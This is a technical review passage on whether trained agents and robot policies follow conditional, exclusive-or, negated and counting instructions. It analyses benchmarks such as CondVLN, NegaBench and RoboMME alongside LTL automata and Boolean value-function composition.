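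A second game from Brooks and colleagues comes closer. The agent has to produce military units, and the instruction lists the buildings each unit requires. These requirements change from episode to episode. Some buildings exist at the start, and random attacks destroy others, so the agent has to skip the lines it doesn't need and repeat those that an attack has undone. The same network did best at every instruction length tested, up to 25 lines, after training on instructions of at most five lines.

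### CondVLN: conditions in simulated buildings

*If, Then, Otherwise* (Lee, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) introduces CondVLN, a benchmark of more than 11,500 conditional instructions for navigation agents. It uses indoor scenes from AI2-THOR and ReplicaCAD, which designers built for simulators, and from Matterport3D and Gibson, which are scans of real buildings. A program generates the instructions from a record of the objects in each room and their arrangement. For example, an agent might be told to go to a stool by the dishwasher if the kitchen has a coffee table, and otherwise to a light below the bathroom sink. To make a condition false, the program uses an object that exists elsewhere in the building but not in that room.

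The instructions vary in how deeply conditions sit inside one another (depth) and in how many follow one another (chain length):

| Category | Depth | Chain length | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 1 | 1 | if A, x; otherwise y |
| Nested | 2 | 1 | if A, then (if B, x; otherwise y); otherwise z |
| Deep nested | 3 | 1 | one more level of nesting |
| Chain | 1 | 2 | if A, x; otherwise, if B, y; otherwise z |
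| Long chain | 1 | 3 | one more "otherwise, if" |
| Nested chain | 2 | 2 | nesting and chaining together |

Some episodes have subgoals, which are places that the agent should reach in order along the correct branch. If episode $i$ has $m_i$ subgoals and the agent reaches the first $k_i$ of them in order, its branch selection accuracy is

$$\text{BSA}_i = \frac{k_i}{m_i}.$$

The conditional success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches every subgoal and the final goal. The ordinary success rate depends only on the final goal.

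The name "branch selection accuracy" is misleading because an agent that picks the right branch but gets lost before the first subgoal scores 0, the same as one that picks the wrong branch.

Another problem is that Lee and colleagues count episodes without subgoals as 1 on both new measures if the agent succeeds, but leave them out if it fails. The conditional success rate can therefore be higher than the ordinary success rate, although it is supposed to be stricter. Suppose 50 of 100 episodes have no subgoals, and an agent succeeds in 15 of them. It also succeeds in 5 of the other 50, reaching every subgoal in those 5. Its success rate is 20%, but leaving out the 35 failures without subgoals gives a conditional success rate of 20 out of 65, or 31%.

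Lee and colleagues tested four agents without retraining them. NaVid and NaVILA are large models fine-tuned for navigation, Open-Nav reasons with a general language model, and VLN-Zero uses a map of objects and their relations. Each cell gives the success rate, branch selection accuracy and conditional success rate, in percent.

| Agent | ReplicaCAD | AI2-THOR | Gibson | Matterport3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
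| NaVid | 16.3 / 15.6 / 9.2 | 18.4 / 12.8 / 11.2 | 1.0 / 1.5 / 0.0 | 5.1 / 2.4 / 0.0 |
| NaVILA | 0.0 / 17.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 16.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 3.0 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 7.0 / 0.0 |
| Open-Nav | 29.0 / 39.2 / 33.3 | 54.0 / 31.8 / 29.9 | 12.0 / 1.6 / 1.1 | 18.0 / 11.4 / 7.1 |
| VLN-Zero | 28.0 / 20.3 / 14.0 | 47.0 / 31.5 / 21.0 | 8.0 / 6.8 / 2.1 | 19.0 / 14.1 / 9.9 |

Open-Nav's conditional success rate in ReplicaCAD is 33.3%, higher than its ordinary success rate of 29.0%. If both figures come from the same run, the conditional rate must leave out at least 13% of the episodes. The number left out also differs between agents, because an agent that fails more often on episodes without subgoals has more failures left out.

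### Telling the agent which branch to take

To measure how much the branching itself hurts performance, Lee and colleagues removed the condition from each instruction. The program that wrote the instructions has access to whether each condition is true, so they could rewrite each instruction to name only the correct destination, after any subgoals in order. They then gave these instructions to VLN-Zero, with everything else unchanged. In this test, which they call the oracle, the agent doesn't have to search, judge the condition or choose a destination, only carry out the instruction.

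| Success rate | ReplicaCAD | AI2-THOR | Gibson | Matterport3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLN-Zero, original instructions | 28.0 | 47.0 | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| VLN-Zero, oracle | 22.0 | 46.0 | 7.0 | 16.0 |

The oracle does slightly worse than VLN-Zero everywhere. If VLN-Zero had chosen its branch by coin toss and failed after every wrong choice, the oracle should have doubled VLN-Zero's success rate, to about 94% in AI2-THOR, but it got 46%. Most of the failures therefore happen in execution, meaning finding the named object, walking to it and stopping there.

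The result doesn't prove that VLN-Zero handles conditions well. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 episodes per set of scenes, so even the six-point gap in ReplicaCAD could be due to chance. VLN-Zero also executes instructions so poorly in Gibson that choosing the right branch every time, instead of guessing, would add only about 3.5 points. Where there are subgoals, the rewritten instruction is a list of places to visit in order, which may be difficult in its own way.

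Lee and colleagues nevertheless report that the oracle improves performance twofold, based on scores for particular categories. These are the conditional success rates:

| Category | VLN-Zero | Oracle | Open-Nav |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 9.0 | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Nested | 11.8 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| Deep nested | 10.1 | 17.6 | 12.3 |
| Chain | 18.5 | 24.6 | 11.5 |
| Long chain | 9.9 | 6.5 | 11.3 |

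The twofold figure compares the oracle with Open-Nav, a different agent, in the deep nested and chain categories. Even there, the ratio is 1.4 for deep nesting and 2.1 for chains. Compared with VLN-Zero, the same agent without the rewriting, the ratios are 1.7 and 1.3. The oracle beats VLN-Zero in four of the five categories, so branching probably lowers performance. But part of the gain may come from listing the subgoals, since the measure rewards reaching them. The oracle also does worse on long chains.

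The oracle's scores range from 6.5% to 24.6% across the categories, although none of its instructions contains an "if". The categories must therefore differ in their routes, targets or omitted episodes as well as in their logic. This weakens Lee and colleagues' conclusion that performance falls as conditions become more complex. Open-Nav fits that pattern, but VLN-Zero does worst on the simple category.

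A robot in a real kitchen has no oracle, but a model can attempt the same rewriting. In *WoW* (2025), a vision-language model checks the first image to see whether a drawer is open, then turns "if the drawer is open, take out the blue cube; otherwise, knock" into instructions for the branch that applies. This worked in a published example, but one example is too little to estimate a success rate, and the first image already showed whether the drawer was open.

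*NavSpace* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2025) tests conditional ("if … otherwise") navigation instructions alongside other kinds. The NaVid model succeeded on 33.0% of the conditional instructions, its best category, compared with 20.0% on average. Those routes may be easier, since random movement also did better than average on them and ended closer to the goal. On a real robot, Yang and colleagues' own model, SNav, completed 1 of 10 conditional instructions and 3 or 4 of 10 in each of the other four categories tested.

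Training on conditional instructions helped in simulation. Yang and colleagues generated "if … otherwise" examples by combining existing routes with objects that were either visible or made up. SNav succeeded on 41.5% of conditional instructions when its training data included these examples and on 26.0% when it didn't.

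## Either-or, only one, and not

Agents can learn to obey "pick up something that isn't a box" or "pick up a box or a yellow object" when the episode ends as soon as they pick up an object. "Craft only a sword or only a pickaxe" is harder to teach and to test, because an agent that has made the sword can still break the instruction at any later step by also making a pickaxe.

### Two meanings of "or"

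Let $a$ be "craft a sword" and $b$ "craft a pickaxe". The inclusive "or" asks for at least one of them and allows both:

$$\mathsf{F}a \lor \mathsf{F}b.$$

The exclusive "or" asks for exactly one:

$$(\mathsf{F}a \land \mathsf{G}\lnot b) \lor (\mathsf{F}b \land \mathsf{G}\lnot a).$$

| Trace | Inclusive | Exclusive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither event | rejects | rejects |
| $a$ | accepts | accepts |
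| $b$ | accepts | accepts |
| $a$, $b$ | accepts | rejects |
| $b$, $a$ | accepts | rejects |
| $a$, $a$ | accepts | accepts |

English "or" can be inclusive or exclusive, and it takes wording like "only" or "not both" to settle which. Even "only" leaves some doubt. The exclusive formula accepts two swords, though someone who asked for "only one" may have wanted a single tool. The formula also forbids nothing except the other tool, while a literal reader could take "craft only a sword" to rule out the crafting table that the sword requires.

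The task automaton for the exclusive "or" has four stages: Neither, Sword, Pickaxe and Both. The first tool the agent makes moves it from Neither to Sword or Pickaxe. Making the other tool then moves it to Both, which it cannot leave. Sword or Pickaxe therefore counts as success only if the agent is still in that stage when the episode ends, whereas in the automaton for "a before b", nothing the agent did after reaching Done affected its success.

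*Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) describes the general pattern. The beginning of a trace can prove that something has happened or that the agent has broken a prohibition, but it can't prove that the agent will keep respecting the prohibition. An exclusive choice includes a prohibition, so a checker can report failure as soon as the agent has used both tools, but it has to wait until the end to report success.

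### When the episode stops at the first success

CrafText ends an episode at the first success, which weakens prohibitions. An agent told to make "exactly one" tool can succeed with the same behaviour as an agent told to make "at least one", because the episode ends before it can make a second.

The effect on a one-sided instruction is stranger. "Craft a sword and never a pickaxe" is $\mathsf{F}a \land \mathsf{G}\lnot b$. If the episode stops at the first success, the agent succeeds whenever it makes a sword without having made a pickaxe earlier, and that is

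$$\lnot b\,\mathsf{U}\,a,$$

the formula for "a before b". The early stop has turned "only" into "before". A high CrafText score on an instruction with "only" would therefore show little about whether the agent understood the word.

One remedy is to let every episode run to its time limit and check the trace then. This delays the reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for a sword made at step 50 has a discounted value of 0.61 if given immediately, but 0.018 if given at step 400. Another remedy is to give the agent an action that declares the task finished, as in the CrafText follow-up with generated plans. The reward can then come early, but the agent can declare success right after making the sword, so the prohibition applies for only a few steps. A prohibition tests the agent only if it has another task after making the sword, such as carrying wood to the lake, during which it might make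 a pickaxe.

### What trial and error teaches about alternatives

Under "make exactly one", an agent may choose whichever tool is easier, and that is perfectly obedient. The trouble is that this one habit satisfies many instructions. Consider an agent that makes a sword and nothing else, whatever the instruction:

| Instruction | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Make a sword | succeeds |
| Make a sword or a pickaxe | succeeds |
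| Make only one of the two | succeeds |
| Make a sword but no pickaxe | succeeds |
| Make a pickaxe but no sword | fails |
| Make both | fails |

If training includes only the first four, the agent never needs to tell them apart. As with order words, the habit also strengthens itself, because the agent earns most of its rewards with the easier tool and practices less with the other. It will fail when the sword is unavailable, or when the choice depends on what it will build.

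Prohibitions are hard for a different reason. With a sparse reward, an agent told to make "a sword but no pickaxe" gets 0 if it makes both tools, the same as if it had found no wood. Training can still discover that episodes with a pickaxe never earn a reward, but only by comparing them with episodes that do. By breaking the prohibition, the agent loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned, so an agent with a 5% chance of making the sword loses very little on average.

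In CrafText, the agent might even gain by making a first pickaxe now. The bonus for that is 0.02, while a 5% chance of the reward is worth about 0.011 with the sword 150 steps away.

A separate penalty, such as $-1$ for the forbidden event, distinguishes disobedience from failure, but it can also discourage the agent from trying. An agent that succeeds in 5% of episodes and accidentally breaks the prohibition in 10% averages $-0.05$, so it would do better standing still.

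### Combining value functions

An agent can also learn a few tasks and then work out "or", "and" and "not" combinations of them by arithmetic, instead of learning each combination by trial and error. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this gives the best possible behaviour if all tasks take place in the same world, actions have predictable results, and tasks differ only in the rewards they give for the goals that end an episode.

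An ordinary value function estimates how much reward the agent can still collect, but it isn't enough for combinations because it reflects only the best goal from each position. Someone who knows the way to the nearest blue object and the nearest square may not know where the nearest blue square is. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train an extended value function $\bar{Q}(s, g, a)$, which estimates the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then heads for goal $g$. During training, the agent receives a large penalty for ending up at any goal other than $g$, so it learns the way to every goal, including those it isn't meant to reach in the current task.

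For tasks $A$ and $B$, the rules are

$$\bar{Q}_{A \lor B} = \max(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B), \qquad \bar{Q}_{A \land B} = \min(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B),$$

$$\bar{Q}_{\lnot A} = (\bar{Q}_{\max} + \bar{Q}_{\min}) - \bar{Q}_A.$$

Here $\bar{Q}_{\max}$ is the value function for the task in which every goal is wanted, and $\bar{Q}_{\min}$ is the value function for the task in which no goal is wanted. The agent then takes the action with the highest value for any goal.

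In this example, a room contains four objects and the episode ends when the agent picks one up. The agent gets a reward of −0.1 for each step before that, 2 for picking up a wanted object, and −0.1 for picking up an unwanted one. The table shows the value of heading straight for each object.

| Object | Steps away | Task "blue" | Task "square" | All wanted | None wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
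| Blue square | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Beige square | 4 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Blue circle | 6 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Purple circle | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.9 | −0.2 |

The rules give the values for new tasks row by row. For "not blue", the beige square gets $(1.6 - 0.5) - (-0.5) = 1.6$. "Exactly one" means "blue or square, but not both blue and square", so it uses all three rules.

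| Object | Blue or square | Blue and square | Not blue | Exactly one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue square | **1.8** | **1.8** | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Beige square | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.6 | **1.6** |
| Blue circle | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| Purple circle | −0.2 | −0.2 | **1.9** | −0.2 |

The bold figures mark the agent's choice. For "blue or square", it takes the blue square two steps away. With "exactly one", it walks past the blue square to the beige square, though it had no training on the exclusive task.

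Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran the same experiment in a simple video game with six objects. Their agent learned two tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. It could then collect objects that were "blue or square", "blue and square", or "blue or square, but not blue squares" without further learning. Two base tasks can be combined into 16 tasks in this way.

Every value in the tables appears in the same row under "all wanted" or "none wanted". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, proved that this always holds under the same conditions, with two possible rewards at the goals. The agent therefore needs to learn only those two value functions and can look up the rest, whereas the original method needed to learn seven base tasks for a world with 40 goals.

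They also give a counterexample for worlds where actions have random results. If the agent may slip, a path beside an object is risky when the agent doesn't want that object but harmless when it does, so the best route to one goal can depend on which others are wanted. In the worst case, every set of wanted goals needs its own policy. In the original experiments, however, composed policies performed at or close to the best possible level in tests with random results.

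### CERLLA: from English to Boolean expressions

The rules apply to Boolean expressions, so a command written as a sentence must first be translated. Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, built CERLLA, an agent that uses a language model to translate BabyAI commands. It has nine extended value functions, one for each of six colours and three types of object. The language model is given these only as numbered symbols, without being told which colour or type each one represents.

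For each command, the language model proposes ten expressions, and the agent tries each one in 100 episodes. If an expression succeeds in at least 92% of them, CERLLA stores it with its command and shows it to the language model as an example when a similar command comes up. CERLLA therefore learns what the symbols mean from success and failure alone. An earlier system by Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies*, covered 18 tasks and only one logical operator, "and".

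CERLLA's 162 tasks include "pick up a box that is not yellow" and "pick up a box or an object that is not yellow". With GPT-4 translating the commands into expressions, it succeeded in 92% of episodes, as often as an agent given the correct expressions. This took 600,000 steps of learning the commands, in addition to 19 million steps of training the value functions. A network trained directly on all the commands reached about 80% after 21 million steps. With GPT-3.5, CERLLA did no better than the directly trained networks, even after two million steps.

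The total number of steps is therefore similar, about 19.6 million against 21 million. CERLLA's advantage is that it can add new commands with little extra training. When Cohen and colleagues trained on half of the commands and tested on the other half, CERLLA did about equally well on both, while the directly trained network did clearly worse on the new ones.

The 80% is also less impressive because an agent can often succeed by chance. On average across the 162 tasks, half of the 18 kinds of object satisfy the command, and 17 of them satisfy "an object that is not yellow or not a box". Each room contains at least one correct object and four others. If those four are drawn evenly from all 18 kinds, an agent that picks up an object at random succeeds in about 60% of episodes.

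None of the 162 tasks uses the exclusive "or". In "pick up a box or a yellow object", a yellow box is fine.

### From one object to a whole episode

Even "blue or square, but not blue squares" describes a single object. In CERLLA's tasks, the episode ends when the agent picks up any object, so it can't take two even if it misunderstands the command. "Make only one" restricts what the agent does after making the first tool, not which features the tool should have.

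The same arithmetic can cover this case if the goals are records of the whole episode instead of objects. The two tools give four possible records: neither, sword only, pickaxe only, and both. "Sword only" and "both" satisfy the task "sword", while "pickaxe only" and "both" satisfy the task "pickaxe". Only "sword only" and "pickaxe only" satisfy the exclusive combination. The agent needs to know its current record at every step and needs an action that ends the episode. Skill Machines, an extension of the Boolean method that Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe, has both features. It adds a list of violated constraints to the state and uses a task automaton to move from one combined skill to the next. The drawback is that the number of records doubles with every event the agent must track, so ten events give 1,024.

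No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate exclusive choice in trained agents. Volovikova and colleagues don't score it separately, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested never have to refrain from anything over time. A suitable test would let the episode continue after the agent makes its first tool, and would remove the materials for the easier tool in some worlds. It would also include the instruction "make both", so that an agent couldn't score well by always making only one.

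### "Not" with new objects

Earlier experiments tested whether an agent that has learned "not" for some objects can apply it to others. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated room with two objects. Under "find a box" it had to find the box, and under "find a not box" it had to find the other object. The agent trained on plain instructions for every object, but on "not" instructions for only some of them.

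| Words practised with "not" | Accuracy on those words | Accuracy on other words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

When tested on new words, the agent trained on six words was more likely than not to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not box" as a name for the other five training objects. That meaning fits every training episode but is useless for a new word.

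León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that six objects can be enough. They gave agents in grid worlds instructions in a formal language. A separate program broke long instructions into steps, so the network had to follow only one at a time. The reward included a penalty for a wrong object, which distinguished that error from an unfinished attempt, as a sparse reward does not.

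Agents generalised "not" from six objects most reliably when each cell of the vision network's output corresponded to one square of the grid. To check that agents were following instructions, León and colleagues put two new objects in a map, one worth $+1$ and the other $-1$. Reliable instructions pointed to the $+1$ object and deceptive ones to the $-1$ object, so an obedient agent should score well with reliable instructions and badly with deceptive ones. Random movement scores 1.

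| Vision network | Objects practised with "not" | Reliable | Deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, not matched to the grid | 6 | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| Matched to the grid | 6 | 2.20 | 0.44 |
| Standard, not matched to the grid | 20 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| Matched to the grid | 20 | 4.40 | 0.14 |

With six objects and reliable instructions, the standard network earned more reward than the matched one even though it did not use the instructions, so comparing the two by reward alone would have favoured the wrong agent.

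León and colleagues also tested whether agents learn only one of two alternatives. Their agents received an "either of these" instruction in a map that contained only the second object named. After practice with six objects, the network matched to the grid scored 1.68 with reliable instructions and 0.75 with deceptive ones, so it had learned something about the second alternative. A standard, unmatched network scored 3.52 and 3.86.

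The two studies differ in too many ways for the vision network to explain the whole gap between 6 words and 100. León and colleagues found that another network, which had struggled with 40 words in the earlier setting, could generalise from 20 objects if they kept the version that did best on a separate set of objects. Hill and colleagues didn't select their agents that way.

### Robots that do the forbidden thing

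Pretrained language models haven't made the problem go away. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, built NegaBench, a simulated benchmark that pairs ordinary instructions with negated ones in the same scene. An instruction might be to put any food except the chips on the plate. The robot succeeds only if it completes the task and respects the exclusion. These are the success rates, in percent, for three VLA models, including Nvidia's GR00T:

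| Model | Training | Ordinary instructions | Negated instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T | ordinary only | 71.1 | 1.1 |
| GR00T | ordinary and negated | 75.5 | 68.9 |
| π0 | ordinary only | 68.2 | 15.4 |
| π0 | ordinary and negated | 71.7 | 71.3 |
| π0.5 | ordinary only | 92.8 | 2.6 |
| π0.5 | ordinary and negated | 91.4 | 88.6 |

The models did well on the ordinary versions, so they had the skills. A score near zero suggests that they went for the named object and overlooked "except". On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 229 of 250 ordinary trials and 31 of 250 negated ones. Practice with negated instructions makes a great difference, as it did for Hill and colleagues' agent.

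Li and colleagues also found a faster remedy, NegaAlign, which needs no demonstrations of negated tasks. It pairs each negated instruction with an ordinary one that satisfies it, such as "put the hamburger on the plate", then trains a few added layers until both instructions have the same effect on how the model processes the image. This raised π0.5 to 88.5% on negated instructions after 4.6 hours of training, compared with 179.9 hours for the full version. Having a language model rewrite each negated instruction as an ordinary one reached only 55.7%.

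NegaAlign adapts the robot to a chosen list of negated instructions, so these scores don't show how it would handle "except" in a sentence outside the list. It also works by giving the robot a permitted target. That solves "anything but the chips", but an instruction to make one tool and then leave the other alone has no replacement target, because the second part only requires the agent not to act.

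Current robot policies seem bad at staying still when no task is requested. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained policies in one simulated layout. With the proper instruction, five of them completed the requested task in 92–96% of episodes. With an empty, neutral or nonsensical instruction, the same five still completed some task in 30.5–94% of episodes, and under the empty instruction none of the six ever stayed still. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of those episodes, but it moved to the stove in 99% of them. The wording largely determined which task the robots did, but the scene alone was enough to make them start one.

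## Counting: at least, exactly and how many times

Agents handle numbers well when they can see the current count. A 2026 agent, playing the simpler version of Craftax with its inventory in view, had to hold a set number of pieces of wood, from one to nine, and succeeded in at least 98% of attempts. Robots that have to press a button two or three times mostly fail, because the button springs back and nothing in the scene shows how many presses they have made.

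### Four demands

A number in an instruction can ask for four different things.

| Demand | Example | What the checker has to look at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold at least $n$ at one time | "Have at least four wood." | the inventory at each moment |
| Collect $n$ in total | "Collect four wood in total." | every gain since the start |
| Stop at exactly $n$ | "Collect four wood and no more." | every gain up to the end of the episode |
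| Repeat an action $n$ times | "Press the button four times." | how often the action happened |

"At least" and "exactly" differ as soon as the agent uses something up. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) sets out the rules of Craftax, in which making a crafting table uses up two wood.

| Order | Event | Wood held | Wood collected so far |
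| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | gather wood | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | gather wood | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | gather wood | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | place a crafting table | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | gather wood | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | gather wood | 3 | 5 |

The agent collects its fourth piece of wood at entry 5, so it satisfies "collect four wood in total". It never holds more than three, so it fails "have at least four wood". It also fails "collect four wood and no more", because it collects a fifth piece at entry 6.

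Pappalardo and colleagues use both kinds of count in one benchmark of 256 written goals. Goals for materials, such as "Have at least 8 wood", refer to what the agent holds at one time, while goals for killing monsters refer to the total kills on a floor.

Repeating an action also differs from reaching a total. One use of Craftax's arrow recipe makes two arrows, so "craft four arrows" takes two actions and "craft arrows four times" makes eight arrows. A robot test in *HeLM* (2026) uses a similar distinction. The robot first presses a button $N$ times and is then told to reach a total of $M$ presses, so it has to remember $N$ and make $M - N$ more.

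### The automaton for "exactly three"

Let $c$ be the event being counted, such as a press of the button. The task automaton for "exactly three" has five stages.

| Stage | If $c$ happens | If the episode ends here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | move to One | failure |
| One | move to Two | failure |
| Two | move to Three | failure |
| Three | move to Too many | success |
| Too many | stay | failure |

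For "exactly $n$" the same design needs $n + 2$ stages, and no smaller automaton works. Suppose one stage stood for both $i$ and $j$ presses, with $i < j \le n + 1$. After $n - i$ further presses, the automaton would have to accept the first case, which has reached $n$, and reject the second, which has passed it, but it would be in the same stage in both cases. "At least $n$" needs only $n + 1$ stages, because the automaton doesn't have to distinguish $n$ presses from more than $n$.

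The memory needed to track one count grows slowly with the target number. An agent needs seven bits to record its stage in "exactly 64". Tracking several counts at once takes more memory. In a task from *KeyMemVLA* (2026), the robot puts a set number of blocks, up to three, in each of two bins. With a target of three for each bin, the automaton needs $4 \times 4 = 16$ stages for the possible pairs of counts and one more for having exceeded a target.

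A fixed order keeps the automaton small. *Remember Smarter* (2026) includes an instruction to press a blue button once, then a purple one twice, then a pink one three times. If any press out of turn counts as a failure, the automaton needs seven states for progress and one for failure. If the robot could press the buttons in any order, the automaton would need $2 \times 3 \times 4 + 1 = 25$ states.

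As with "only one", the checker can't confirm success until the agent has finished, so robot benchmarks often include a closing action. In *FM-VLA* (2026), for example, the robot opens its gripper after the last press.

### What LTL can and cannot count

To count in LTL, we need one more operator. $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next") holds at a step if there is a following step and $\varphi$ holds there. "At least $n$ times", written $A_n$, is then

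$$A_1 = \mathsf{F}c, \qquad A_{n+1} = \mathsf{F}(c \land \mathsf{X}A_n).$$

Without $\mathsf{X}$, a single press would satisfy $\mathsf{F}(c \land \mathsf{F}c)$, because "eventually" includes the present step. "Exactly three" is $A_3 \land \lnot A_4$, and every other fixed number works the same way.

No LTL formula can express "an even number of times". Suppose the agent presses the button at every step. All steps then look alike, so a formula without $\mathsf{X}$ has the same truth value for every trace length. Each $\mathsf{X}$ moves one step forward, which lets the formula detect the end of the trace from one step further away. A formula with at most $d$ nested $\mathsf{X}$ operators can therefore distinguish lengths up to $d$, but it has the same truth value for all longer traces. "Exactly three" has $d = 3$ and rejects every length above three, whereas "an even number" would have to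 keep alternating between accepting and rejecting as the length grows.

LTL can express "exactly 64" but not "an even number", although the automaton for "exactly 64" needs 66 stages and the one for "an even number" has only two, Even and Odd. LTL can match only automata in which repeating the same events never leads round a loop of different stages. Presses move the even-number automaton back and forth between Even and Odd, which is such a loop. They never return the automaton for an exact number, such as three or 64, to an earlier stage.

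This limit matters little in practice. If an episode has at most 4,096 steps, as in Pappalardo and colleagues' benchmark, a very long formula can list all 2,049 possible even counts. Linear dynamic logic, the other language that De Giacomo and Vardi examined, can express "an even number" directly.

### When the inventory keeps the count

The wood results come from *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, which also covers Craftax-Classic, the simpler version of the game. The goals are exact amounts, and the agent can check each one from its current observation. These are success rates after a billion training steps.

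| Number to hold | Wood | Stone | Coal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The number nine is no obstacle for wood or stone. Coal becomes harder with every piece, most likely because it is scarcer.

In the full game, a smaller number can be much harder than a larger one.

| Number to hold | Arrows | Torches |
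| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The recipes explain this pattern. Arrows are made in pairs, so an agent that needs exactly one has to find it in a chest or make two and shoot one. It can't shoot until it has found a bow on the floor below. Torches are made in fours, and the agent can place the extras, so holding exactly one takes three more actions than holding four.

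These results provide no evidence about number words. The agent receives each goal as one of a fixed list of labels and trains on all of them, so it never has to work out what "seven" means from knowing "six". The test of exactness is also easy. Wood comes one piece at a time, so an agent that starts with none and keeps gathering passes through every number, and the goal counts as reached as soon as it holds the right one. The test is harder when the agent already holds too much wood, which can happen in training because a new goal follows in the same world after each success.

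Pappalardo and colleagues give their agent sentences, which a frozen language model turns into vectors. But "have at least $n$" doesn't require the agent to read the number. The episode ends at the first success, so an agent that gathers wood without stopping satisfies "at least 2" and "at least 64" alike. The task is still hard because it is long. An agent trained only on "Have at least 64 wood" never succeeded after about 1.5 billion steps. When the curriculum included other goals and a language model judged which ones would help, the average success rate reached 17%. In the best run, the curriculum favoured smaller amounts of wood first and moved to 64 as the agent mastered them.

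### Counts the agent has to remember

An agent can see the count in some tasks but must remember it in others. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) contains one task of each kind. In "stack three red blocks", the robot can see from the stack how many blocks it has placed, but in "push the red button three times", it has to remember how many times it has pushed.

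A policy without memory has a low ceiling on the second kind. Suppose the scene looks the same before the first press and after every press. Such a policy must then choose in the same way each time, pressing again with probability $1 - p$ and stopping with probability $p$. It makes exactly $n$ presses with probability

$$(1-p)^n\,p,$$

which is largest when $p = 1/(n+1)$.

| Presses requested | Best possible success rate without memory |
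| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.07 |

A policy can reach this ceiling only if it reads the number correctly and never misses the button. Real scenes often contain small clues, such as the position of the arm, so the ceiling is approximate. *RoboMemArena* (2026) describes the same difficulty in tasks such as pouring exactly twice, where the scene looks nearly identical before each pour.

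To measure how much memory helps, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMME*, trained versions of π0.5 on 100 demonstrations for each of 16 simulated tasks, four of which involve counting. In those four, the robot has to pick and place a cube a given number of times, swing a cube between two targets a given number of times, put a given number of cubes in a bin, or press a button when a moving cube reaches a target for, say, the third time.

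| Success rate (%) | Pick and place | Swing | Fill bin | Stop cube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 without memory | 42.9 | 35.6 | 30.0 | 6.7 |
| π0.5 with images sampled from the episode so far | 87.3 | 92.0 | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| π0.5 told the correct next step | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 49.7 |
| People choosing the next step | 100.0 | 80.0 | 96.0 | 78.0 |

In the third row, the simulator counts and tells the robot what to do next. The robot then never fails the first two tasks, so it has the skills they need. The version with past images has to read the number and keep count itself, and it still succeeds in about 90% of episodes. So for numbers like those in training, the version without memory fails these two tasks mostly because it forgets. When the task is to stop the cube, the robot fails half the time even with correct instructions, probably because the press needs precise timing.

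Newer methods have improved on this. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports an average of 70.8% on the four counting tasks, compared with 65.2% for the version with past images. On a real robot, its policy succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts at picking three times and 28 of 30 at swinging twice. But each real-robot task had one fixed number, so the robot could learn it as a routine. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) adds a memory of past actions to π0.5. In real-robot tests with 20 attempts each, this raised success from 85% to 100% on a task with two cycles. Success also rose on two tasks with three repetitions, but only to 35% (from 15%) and 55% (from 30%).

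Remembering images may not be enough either. In *FM-VLA*, a press counts only if the button clicks, and the button barely moves, so the robot must infer the count from the forces on its wrist. A robot that counts a soft tap as a press will stop one press too early, even if it understood the instruction and remembered every movement.

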